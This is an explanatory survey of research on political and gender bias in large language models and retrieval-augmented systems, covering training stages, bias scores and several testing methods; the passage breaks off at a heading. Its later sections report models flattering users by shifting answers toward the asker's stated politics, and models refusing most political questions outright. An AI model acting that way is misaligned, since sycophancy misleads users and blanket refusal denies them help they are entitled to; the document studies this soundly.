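# Political and gender bias in large language models, with and without retrieved documents

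## What the two biases are and how a model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots run on these models, and people ask them about public affairs and about other people. Political bias is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one side of politics, and gender bias is a consistent tilt in how those answers represent men and women.

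Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, found both biases in a test of six openly available models. In one task, the models had to name a single person, such as a famous athlete who has broken several records. In the other, they had to choose the better of two answers to a disputed question, one liberal and one conservative (in the United States sense, roughly left and right). All six models named men more often than women. Four picked the liberal statement far more often than the conservative one, a fifth picked it slightly more often, and the sixth favored neither. Each question had a suitable answer on either side, so the explanation must lie in how developers build the models and in the input the models receive when they answer.

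### From text prediction to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented each stage in *Olmo 3* and released the data used in each.

The first and by far the largest stage is text prediction, or pretraining. The program works through a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum over the text of

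−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The quantity contains no term for truth or balance. If one phrase often follows another in the data, the model learns to expect it. Olmo 3 went through about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, then 100 billion tokens of more selected material, then a shorter run of long documents. The product is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in answering questions or following instructions.

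Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token. The conversational version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million requests in this step. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

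The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one request, a scoring procedure gives each a score, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first answer more likely, with a weight of 0.3, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.1.

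The order of post-training stages is not fixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, including Apertus 1.5 and a variant of Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5's developers put reinforcement learning before preference training, while the Olmo 3 variant goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning.

A skew can enter at any of these points. The training text itself may be skewed. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. Fine-tuning adds the habits of whoever writes the example answers, which today is often another model. Ettinger and colleagues took many of their example answers from DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-4.1. They also removed examples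 whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". That filter may well have been sensible for their purpose, but it is a political decision about training data, and we know about it only because they published their recipe.

In preference training, a person or a program decides which answer is better. For part of the Olmo 3 data the judge was a GPT model, and Ettinger and colleagues noticed that such judges tend to prefer longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs it had judged, the preferred answer was longer by 538 tokens or more. A model trained on such pairs becomes wordy, so the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. A judge's preference for one way of framing abortion or taxation could reach the model in the same way, and it would be harder to detect than a difference in length.

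Reinforcement learning can introduce bias in a similar way. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, but for open-ended conversation, the Olmo 3 team had another language model grade each answer between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. Some of the requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that includes political debates.

### Answering from documents

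On its own, a model answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. Many products add a search step, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches documents related to the question and gives the model both, mainly to reduce invented facts.

The documents come from a fixed collection, the corpus. A second and much smaller model, the embedder, turns every document into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the embedder turns that into a vector too, and the system looks for the documents whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between question q and document d:

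cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The system copies the text of the nearest document, or the nearest few, into the prompt before the question. The language model then predicts its answer token by token as before, but from a prompt that includes the retrieved text. Kim and colleagues used an embedder with 109 million parameters and attached it to language models with up to 405 billion.

The embedder, the corpus and the language model can each be biased, and their biases can work in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about a famous singer. An embedder biased towards men might retrieve a page on Michael Jackson, while a corpus mostly about women makes a page on Whitney Houston more likely. The language model has its own bias whichever page is retrieved.

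The effects of the corpus and the embedder are hard to separate. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a corpus of short biographies of historical figures and asked neutral questions about people in 55 occupations. About three quarters of the biographies described men, but among the documents ranked first in the search, nine in ten did. These two figures alone are not enough to tell whether the embedder favoured men or the corpus had a higher share of men in those occupations than overall.

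The wording of the question can also change the search results. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) altered only a demographic detail in each question, such as a person's race or gender, that had no bearing on the answer. Before the language model generated any text, the search results had already changed enough to count as a fairness violation in 28.5 per cent of cases.

### Skew without error

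Kim and colleagues define bias as a systematic skew in the identities, opinions or perspectives that appear in a set of documents or outputs. Because the definition applies to the set, a single reply is weak evidence of bias in this sense, however one-sided it looks. For example, William Shakespeare is a good answer to the question of who wrote memorable plays. A hundred such answers could all be correct and all name men, and the skew would show only in the full set.

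The word "bias" also suggests to many readers that something needs correcting, so Ceron and colleagues write about a model's political "stances" instead. Both terms can refer to the same measured quantity. Calling it a bias need not imply that an even split would be the right result, which is a separate dispute.

Gender bias can mean either representation skew or stereotyping. A model has a representation skew if it names or makes up people of one gender more often than the other, for example if it names a man eight times in ten when asked for famous athletes. Stereotyping is tying a gender to particular jobs or traits, such as writing "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer.

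A model can show gender stereotyping without representation skew, or the reverse. Suppose a model writes fifty stories about nurses, all of them women, and fifty about engineers, all of them men. Its stereotyping is complete even though it has written about equal numbers of women and men. A second model might make three quarters of the people in every occupation men, which is a large representation skew with no link between gender and job. Training a model not to stereotype can therefore leave its representation skew unchanged. Kim and colleagues suspect that this explains their results, and that post-training has targeted pronouns and occupations but not the names of public figures, though they did not test this.

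### The bias score

To put a number on a skew, Kim and colleagues adapted a measure from research on search engines. Take a set S of outputs and two opposing groups, 1 and 2. For each output s, let g₁(s) be 1 if the output favours group 1 and 0 if it does not, and define g₂(s) likewise. The bias score is

b = (1/|S|) Σ [g₁(s) − g₂(s)],

the share of outputs on one side minus the share on the other. By convention group 1 is conservative or female and group 2 is liberal or male. A score of −1 therefore means that every output was liberal (or male), and +1 that every output was conservative (or female).

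Suppose a model answers 100 political questions and gives 70 liberal answers, 20 conservative ones and 10 that take neither side. Its score is (20 − 70)/100 = −0.50. A model with 75 liberal and 25 conservative answers also scores −0.50, although it took a side every time.

The formula can be applied to any part of a RAG system. Model bias is the formula's result for the model answering alone, retrieval bias is the result for the retrieved documents, and system bias is the result for the answers the model writes when given those documents. Because all three are on the same scale, researchers can examine how much of a skew in the documents carries over into the answers.

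A score near zero can hide a strong bias in the answers a model does give, because refusals count as zero, as do answers that are neutral or present both sides. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Mistral 7B, answering without documents, refused every gender question and scored exactly 0. Gemma 2 9B scored −0.10 on politics, which looks nearly balanced, but it refused 89 per cent of the questions. Dividing −0.10 by the 11 per cent it answered gives about −0.91, so nearly all its actual choices were liberal. Llama 3.1 8B refused nothing and scored −0.72, so its raw score makes it look much more biased than Gemma, although the answers it gave were less biased. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not treat refusal as evidence of fairness, and they report the refusal rate next to the score.

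The same Gemma model got an almost identical score, −0.14, in the earlier test by Kim and colleagues, but its behaviour was very different. That test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B, which leaves no room for a refusal, so the low score there did reflect a near-even split.

Measuring political bias also requires deciding which side an output favours. Kim and colleagues' political statements were already labelled, but for documents they used the language model GPT-4o-mini, asking it, yes or no, whether each text contained a liberal view and then whether it contained a conservative one. On a small set of political documents to be labelled left, centre or right, the model agreed with human judges 60 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time. The model is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but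 small differences between scores based on such labels deserve little weight.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports a "bias score", but it measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. A score of 0.5 is neutral on that scale but would indicate a strong skew on the scale of Kim and colleagues.

### Why the research leans on open models

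The makers of many commercial chatbots publish neither the parameters nor the training data. Outsiders can question these systems and count the answers, but they cannot look for the cause. Developers of open-weight models, such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, publish the parameters. Researchers can run these models under fixed conditions, read the probability of each possible answer, connect the models to any embedder and corpus, or retrain them.

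A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and its intermediate versions, called checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another fully open model, released with its datasets, its code and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Researchers can give the same test to every checkpoint to see when a tendency appears. Yahia and colleagues did this for stereotypes, testing more than 780 checkpoints.

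*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used the method to narrow down the cause of a tendency to favour harmless options. In the conversational version of Olmo 3.1, this tendency was flat through fine-tuning and jumped at preference training. In the reasoning version, which went through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near the level of the base model. The preference data ranked chat replies for the conversational version and the quality of reasoning for the reasoning version. Since both versions had preference training, the difference in results points to the content of the data as the source.

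Few models allow this kind of work. Of the three that Ceron and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 had its post-training data and intermediate checkpoints available. Fully open models also tend to share sources (Olmo 3 and an earlier Apertus model have two large datasets in common), so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were independent. Anyone can inspect the data, but few can afford to change it and train again. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million. Much of the evidence on the source of a leaning is therefore correlational or based on smaller models than the ones most people use.

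## How political leaning is tested and which way models lean

Researchers test a language model's political leaning in five main ways. They give it a questionnaire, compare its answers with opinion polls, have it vote on parliamentary motions, classify the texts it writes on request, or ask readers to judge its answers. Most models come out left of centre on most of these tests, but the size of the lean varies a good deal, and a few models lean left on some tests and right on others.

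### Questionnaires

Outside researchers most often use quizzes written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements on subjects such as globalisation and abortion. The respondent rates how much they agree with each, and the ratings produce two coordinates, one for economics (left to right) and one for social matters (libertarian to authoritarian).

In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 models a series of such tests. According to a summary in AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024), all 24 models gave largely progressive answers, including Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

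*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, repeated the exercise on seven chatbots in 2025, using Rozado's wording. It used the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that places people on a line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times, in a new chat each time, and entered the most frequent answer. When a chatbot declined to answer, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options.

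The mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of centre, apart from Grok. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's test, yet the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused every question. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative, was the most conservative on both quizzes, but it changed its answer on 42.5 per cent of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Although Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets, it still scored on the left. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, so this is a weak test of whether sources can shift a model's political leaning.

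Election quizzes, which match voters with parties, can run the same test on another country's political scale. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers gave such quizzes to GPT and Gemini models and to four families of open-weight models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen). All of them were at or to the left of the centre of Danish politics, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

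The team also asked chatbots to recommend a party to invented voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots over-recommended parties from across the political spectrum: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market, right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some never put the Conservatives or the centre-right party Venstre first. A model's own quiz answers are evidently a poor guide to its voting advice.

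*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger instruction-trained models fell mostly in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, while smaller ones gave only a weak signal. The test was designed so that a model that ignores the content of the statements, for instance by always picking the first option, scores near the centre. A small model near the centre may therefore have no consistent position.

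In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones. Closed models tend to be larger, so the gap may be due as much to size as to openness.

The main weakness of questionnaires is that they don't reflect how most people use chatbots. Fixed options force a model to take a position when it might otherwise have explained the dispute, and the questionnaire's author decides which issues count. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, also warn that ready-made ideological categories can impose a framing, and compare models topic by topic instead.

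### Comparison with opinion surveys

Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes a tool that compares models' answers with public opinion. Unlike a quiz score, this kind of comparison can show how many people share a model's views. In such a test, the researcher gives the model a question from a public opinion poll, with the same answer options. The researcher then reads off the probability of each option, or asks the question many times and counts the answers, and compares the resulting distribution with the public's.

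A suitable measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance. For a question whose K options run in order from one end of a scale to the other, it is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k = 1, …, K − 1,

where F(k) is the share of the public that chose option k or an earlier one, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The result is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

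Suppose a poll asks about higher taxes on the wealthy, with these invented results in per cent:

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Whole public | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Democrats | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Republicans | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |

The model's running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and the public's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The differences add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0, out of a possible 3. The same calculation gives 0.25 for Democrats and 1.75 for Republicans, so on this question the model answers much like Democrats.

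The distance from the whole public is harder to interpret. A second model that always answered "somewhat support" would be 0.9 away from the public, almost as far as the first, despite its milder view. Part of that distance arises because the model always gives one answer, while the public's answers are spread across four. Comparing the model with separate groups, as in the last two rows, helps distinguish a political lean from a lack of variety in the model's answers.

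In a test that The Washington Post ran in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro both produced arguments against the death penalty. Most Americans have supported it for decades, according to the Gallup polls cited in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. This rough comparison between the models' answers and public opinion holds only for the public that was polled, because an opinion on the left in one country can be the majority view in another.

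### Votes on parliamentary motions

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, tested models on motions that parliaments had voted on instead of a quiz. They collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, far more than the few dozen statements in a typical quiz. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble usually argues for it. The model had to reply "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option in the Spanish test, and the researchers compared its votes with those of each party.

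Chen and colleagues also placed the models on two scales that political scientists regularly use to rate European parties, economic left to right and cultural progressive to traditional. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they checked the regression by holding out one party at a time, the votes accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the political scientists' ratings.

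In all three countries, the models' answers agreed most with the positions of left-wing and green parties and least with those of conservative and far-right parties. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish showed the same pattern as the general-purpose models.

In the Netherlands, the models scored near the middle of both 0-to-10 scales, at about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one. The progressive Dutch parties score 1 to 2 on the cultural scale. Chen and colleagues describe the models as centre-left and liberal-progressive, which fits their Norwegian results better than their Dutch ones.

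The agreement figures also depend on how readily a model votes "for". A model that approved every motion would agree most with whichever party approved the most motions, whatever its politics. On the map for Spain, the models' positions form a nearly straight diagonal line, possibly because a single habit of this kind accounts for much of the difference between them.

Open models differed in how firmly they voted. For each motion Chen and colleagues took the probabilities of the two words, P₊ for "for" and P₋ for "against", and calculated

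certainty = max(P₊, P₋) / (P₊ + P₋),

which runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the certainty is 0.75. The two GPT models were nearly always close to 1 and Llama 3 8B was fairly high, while Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and DeepSeek 7B were often much less certain. Mistral also gave no usable answer to 15 per cent of the Dutch motions. Agreement with a party means less when many of the votes behind it were close to a toss-up.

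In a second experiment, the researchers attributed each motion to every party in the parliament in turn, without changing its text. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions without a label and 48 of them under a party's name, its score for that party is −12. Most models, especially GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, supported motions less often under the name of a right-wing party. Llama 2 7B supported them more often under every party's name. Mistral 7B's support hardly changed under the names of Dutch and Spanish parties but fell under those of nearly all the Norwegian ones, which is hard to explain as ideology.

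All ten models are small or old by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots. A one-word vote also leaves out what a longer answer might add, such as the case for the other side.

### Texts written on request

People more often ask a chatbot to explain or draft something than to take a side, so some researchers let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its answers.

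Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the rest. It was the only model to include an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force.

Grok 4.3 produced more purely right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, including one on transgender rights that matched Musk's public position. Even so, 40 per cent of its answers were purely left-leaning, a larger share than were purely right-leaning. Arya, which had been the most conservative chatbot in the Brookings quizzes, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Gab may have changed the model since those quizzes, or its training may have taught Arya how to answer quiz questions without much changing how it writes about politics.

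The largest recent study of this type, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from election quizzes, with 77 writing tasks that real users had given to chatbots, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, for a total of 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 overall. The models mostly argued for whichever side the request took, so only the neutral version helps measure their default leanings.

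Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of five classes from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. The team has not finished checking these labels against human judgement. This check matters because models can be better at recognising one political side than the other. The models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left material but only 2.0 per cent of far-right material. The Swedish classifier's task was easier because it involved judging only whether a text favoured the proposal.

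Some companies' models get very different results on the two tests. In the table, a Swedish issue counts for a model if at least half of the model's neutral-version texts on that issue fell into the class.

| Model family | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, US test (The Decoder) | Issues with mostly balanced texts, out of 107 (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Issues with mostly "only pro" texts, out of 107 (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
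|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 77 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | 38 |
| Claude | 43% | 31 | 21 |
| Grok | 40% | 9 | 50 |
| Gemini | 7% | 43 | 27 |
| Mistral | not tested | 22 | 31 |

GPT was the most one-sided model in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The studies used different versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as different questions and languages, so it is unclear why the results differ. But the contrast is a good reason not to call a company's models slanted or balanced based on one test.

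To compare the models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 ("only pro") to −2 ("only con") and averaged the scores for each issue. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts at +2, one at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2. Its position is therefore

(22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46,

against an average of +0.83 for the other five models. Grok also stood apart on migration and crime. It favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), an issue on which the others averaged close to zero.

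The election quizzes supplied each party's position, scored −2, −1, +1 or +2. On average across 97 issues, all six models were nearest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, who stand slightly left of centre on the Swedish scale, but the margins were tiny. Grok was practically as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party, and no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

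This could be consistent with the American results. An earlier study with a similar design found every model it tested closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, but Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally further to the left than the United States. Text that is centrist by Swedish standards could therefore count as liberal in the United States.

The models may also be less centrist than they appear. The five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but on average they also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which is a conservative demand, and prison sentences for children (+0.63). No model wrote mostly critical texts on any of the 107 proposals. Some of the neutral requests may have encouraged supportive texts, such as the request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. If models tend to support whatever proposal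 they receive, their support for left-wing and right-wing proposals partly cancels out, and the average falls in the middle.

The distance measure has a similar weakness. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party and would appear closest to the party with the mildest positions. GPT comes near this case because many of its texts are balanced, so its closeness to the Social Democrats is weak evidence of agreement with them.

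AI companies also test their own models and report more favourable results. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Because that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code, the figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for the open-weight Llama 4. A model that helps both sides equally when asked could do well on this test and still argue for one side when the user has not named one.

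The newest models in any of these tests came out in the first half of 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

### Judgement by readers

In the remaining method, members of the public score the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and judged their slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 18 judgements each, for a total of 180,126.

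On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One answer, from a model by Qwen's maker, Alibaba, argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness". It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers placed it on the left.

Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans also saw a stronger slant. Because the ratings depend on the reader's party, they cannot establish exactly how far a model leans. But Democrats had no obvious partisan motive to see a slant towards their own side, so their ratings make it harder to attribute the result to Republican grievance.

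Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. xAI's models came second, and readers from both parties placed them on the left despite the company's promises of unbiased answers. Google's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral, which agrees with Gemini's result in The Washington Post's test a year later. DeepSeek's were too, but a newer DeepSeek model was among the most one-sided in the Post's test. The two results are not enough to tell whether the model had changed or only the method.

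Readers' impressions measure slant but not accuracy. Hall acknowledges that people may find a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. This is less of a problem for topics like the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently, than for topics where the facts favour one side.

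## How the test itself changes the result

Most of the tests described so far used one fixed form of each question and did not tell the model who was asking. Röttger and colleagues questioned this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), finding that a model's answers to the Political Compass Test changed with the wording of the prompt, and again when the model could write freely instead of choosing an option. Studies from 2026 varied the asker, the wording, the language and the kind of question, which helps show how much of the leftward lean comes from the models rather than the tests.

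### The asker's politics

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, changed only what they told the model about the person asking. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. In the first phase, the models answered the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz and more than 1,500 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, with no introduction from the person asking. Pew's data show how Democrats and Republicans answered 1,540 of the survey questions, so the researchers could calculate the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and each party's, and count the questions on which the model was closer to the Democrats.

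The second phase used both quizzes again, along with the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most. This time the researchers compared the plain question with versions that began with one of five introductions. One introduction read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The other three presented the asker as a university researcher studying AI, a researcher at a progressive think tank, or a researcher at a conservative think tank. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

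When the prompt did not introduce the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. When it introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of survey questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six moved to the right of centre. The progressive introduction had much less effect, moving answers an average of 0.010 towards the Democrats, compared with 0.081 towards the Republicans for the conservative one.

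In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, the researchers asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear, then asked for its own answer. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats (range across models) | Cases in which models named the Democratic option as the one the asker wanted |
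|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political tests partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the asker seems to want. They argue that a model responds to an unidentified asker as if to a researcher who expects a liberal answer, so even a prompt meant to be neutral pushes its answers to the left.

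### Sycophancy, a ceiling or compliance

The experiment leaves little doubt that a stated identity changes the answers. It is less clear whether the default lean is a form of sycophancy, because two other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

A ceiling effect may explain why the conservative introduction shifted the models' answers more than the progressive one did. The models already sided with Democrats on about three quarters of the questions, which left little room to move further left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive introduction raised that share from 73.5 to 89 per cent, or 58 per cent of the way to 100. The conservative introduction lowered it from 73.5 to 28.5 per cent, or 61 per cent of the way to zero. By this rough calculation, the two introductions were about equally strong relative to the room available. Törnberg and Schimmel say that a ceiling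 fits their data, but they reject the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues.

The eight-to-one ratio also depends on which runs and which measure are used. When the researchers ran the test three more times and averaged all four runs, the shift towards the Democrats was zero, so there was no meaningful ratio. The conservative shift barely changed. When the effect is measured in shares of questions instead of distances, the progressive introduction moved the models by 10 to 17 points, which is well over an eighth of the conservative effect.

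The other explanation is that the models have a real lean but readily follow instructions. A model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis of the Political Compass by default, +6.94 when told to adopt a free-market persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one.

Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models predicted the asker would prefer a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained nothing resembling an instruction. This evidence is weaker than it seems because each model gave its prediction and its own answer in the same reply. A left-leaning model may simply have attributed its own answer to the asker.

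Two of their smaller tests are also evidence against the idea that the models assume a liberal asker by default. When the models described the likely asker, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. But the models rated this person 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is close to the middle. The researchers also tried introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree with a postal survey. These introductions changed the average distance from the Democrats by at most 0.035, while introducing the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by 0.47 on the same questions. If the lean came mainly from adjusting answers to suit a liberal academic, introducing the asker as a retiree should have reduced it much more.

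Törnberg and Schimmel also point to a correlation of +0.80 across the six models between the default lean to the left and the shift to the right under the conservative introduction. They argue that a fixed ideology would make the most left-leaning models the hardest to move, whereas these models moved most. But six models are very few. The usual test gives

t = 0.80 × √(6 − 2) / √(1 − 0.80²) = 2.67,

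just short of the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one.

The correlation is also partly built into the calculation, because a model's default lean is used to compute its shift. Let B be the default lean and C the lean under the conservative introduction, so that the shift is B − C. Even if B and C were uncorrelated and varied equally across models, the correlation between B and B − C would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is not far below the observed +0.80.

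The correlation is some evidence that the most left-leaning of these six models were not especially resistant to a conservative asker. It cannot distinguish sycophancy from compliance, since either could bring all the models to a similar conservative position wherever they started. The models most likely have a real default lean that is easy to override. Sycophancy may add to that lean, but the experiment does not show by how much.

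### Labels, opinions and conversations

Other studies confirm that models adapt to the user's politics, but they don't confirm that models adapt mainly to conservatives. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items written to contain evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the most responsive models moved by up to 9 points for right-leaning groups and 7 for left-leaning ones.

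Fu and colleagues also tested opinions without a label. The models most responsive to labels tended to be the least responsive to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 followed labels closely but moved away from whatever opinion the user expressed, so a sycophancy test that used only opinions would have missed its strong response to labels.

In ordinary use, people more often reveal their politics gradually in conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) simulated this with 7,500 scripted conversations across six systems. The user made several remarks that revealed a randomly assigned view, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers to the abortion question from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

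GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when it was given no information about the user, 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. These shifts of 1.6 and 2.0 points were much more even than those in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Grok 4.3 responded less evenly, giving anti-abortion answers to conservatives and roughly centrist ones to liberals.

The other main result concerns refusals, which Timoneda defined to include answers that described both sides without taking one. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 per cent of the time, while the other five systems refused 76 to 100 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of those to everyone else. A test that demands a single letter, as Törnberg and Schimmel's did, cannot detect these differences in refusal rates. Scoring refusals as 5 also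 hides them, just as counting refusals as zero can hide a lean in the bias score.

The same systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on abortion is specific to the topic.

### Wording, language and answer format

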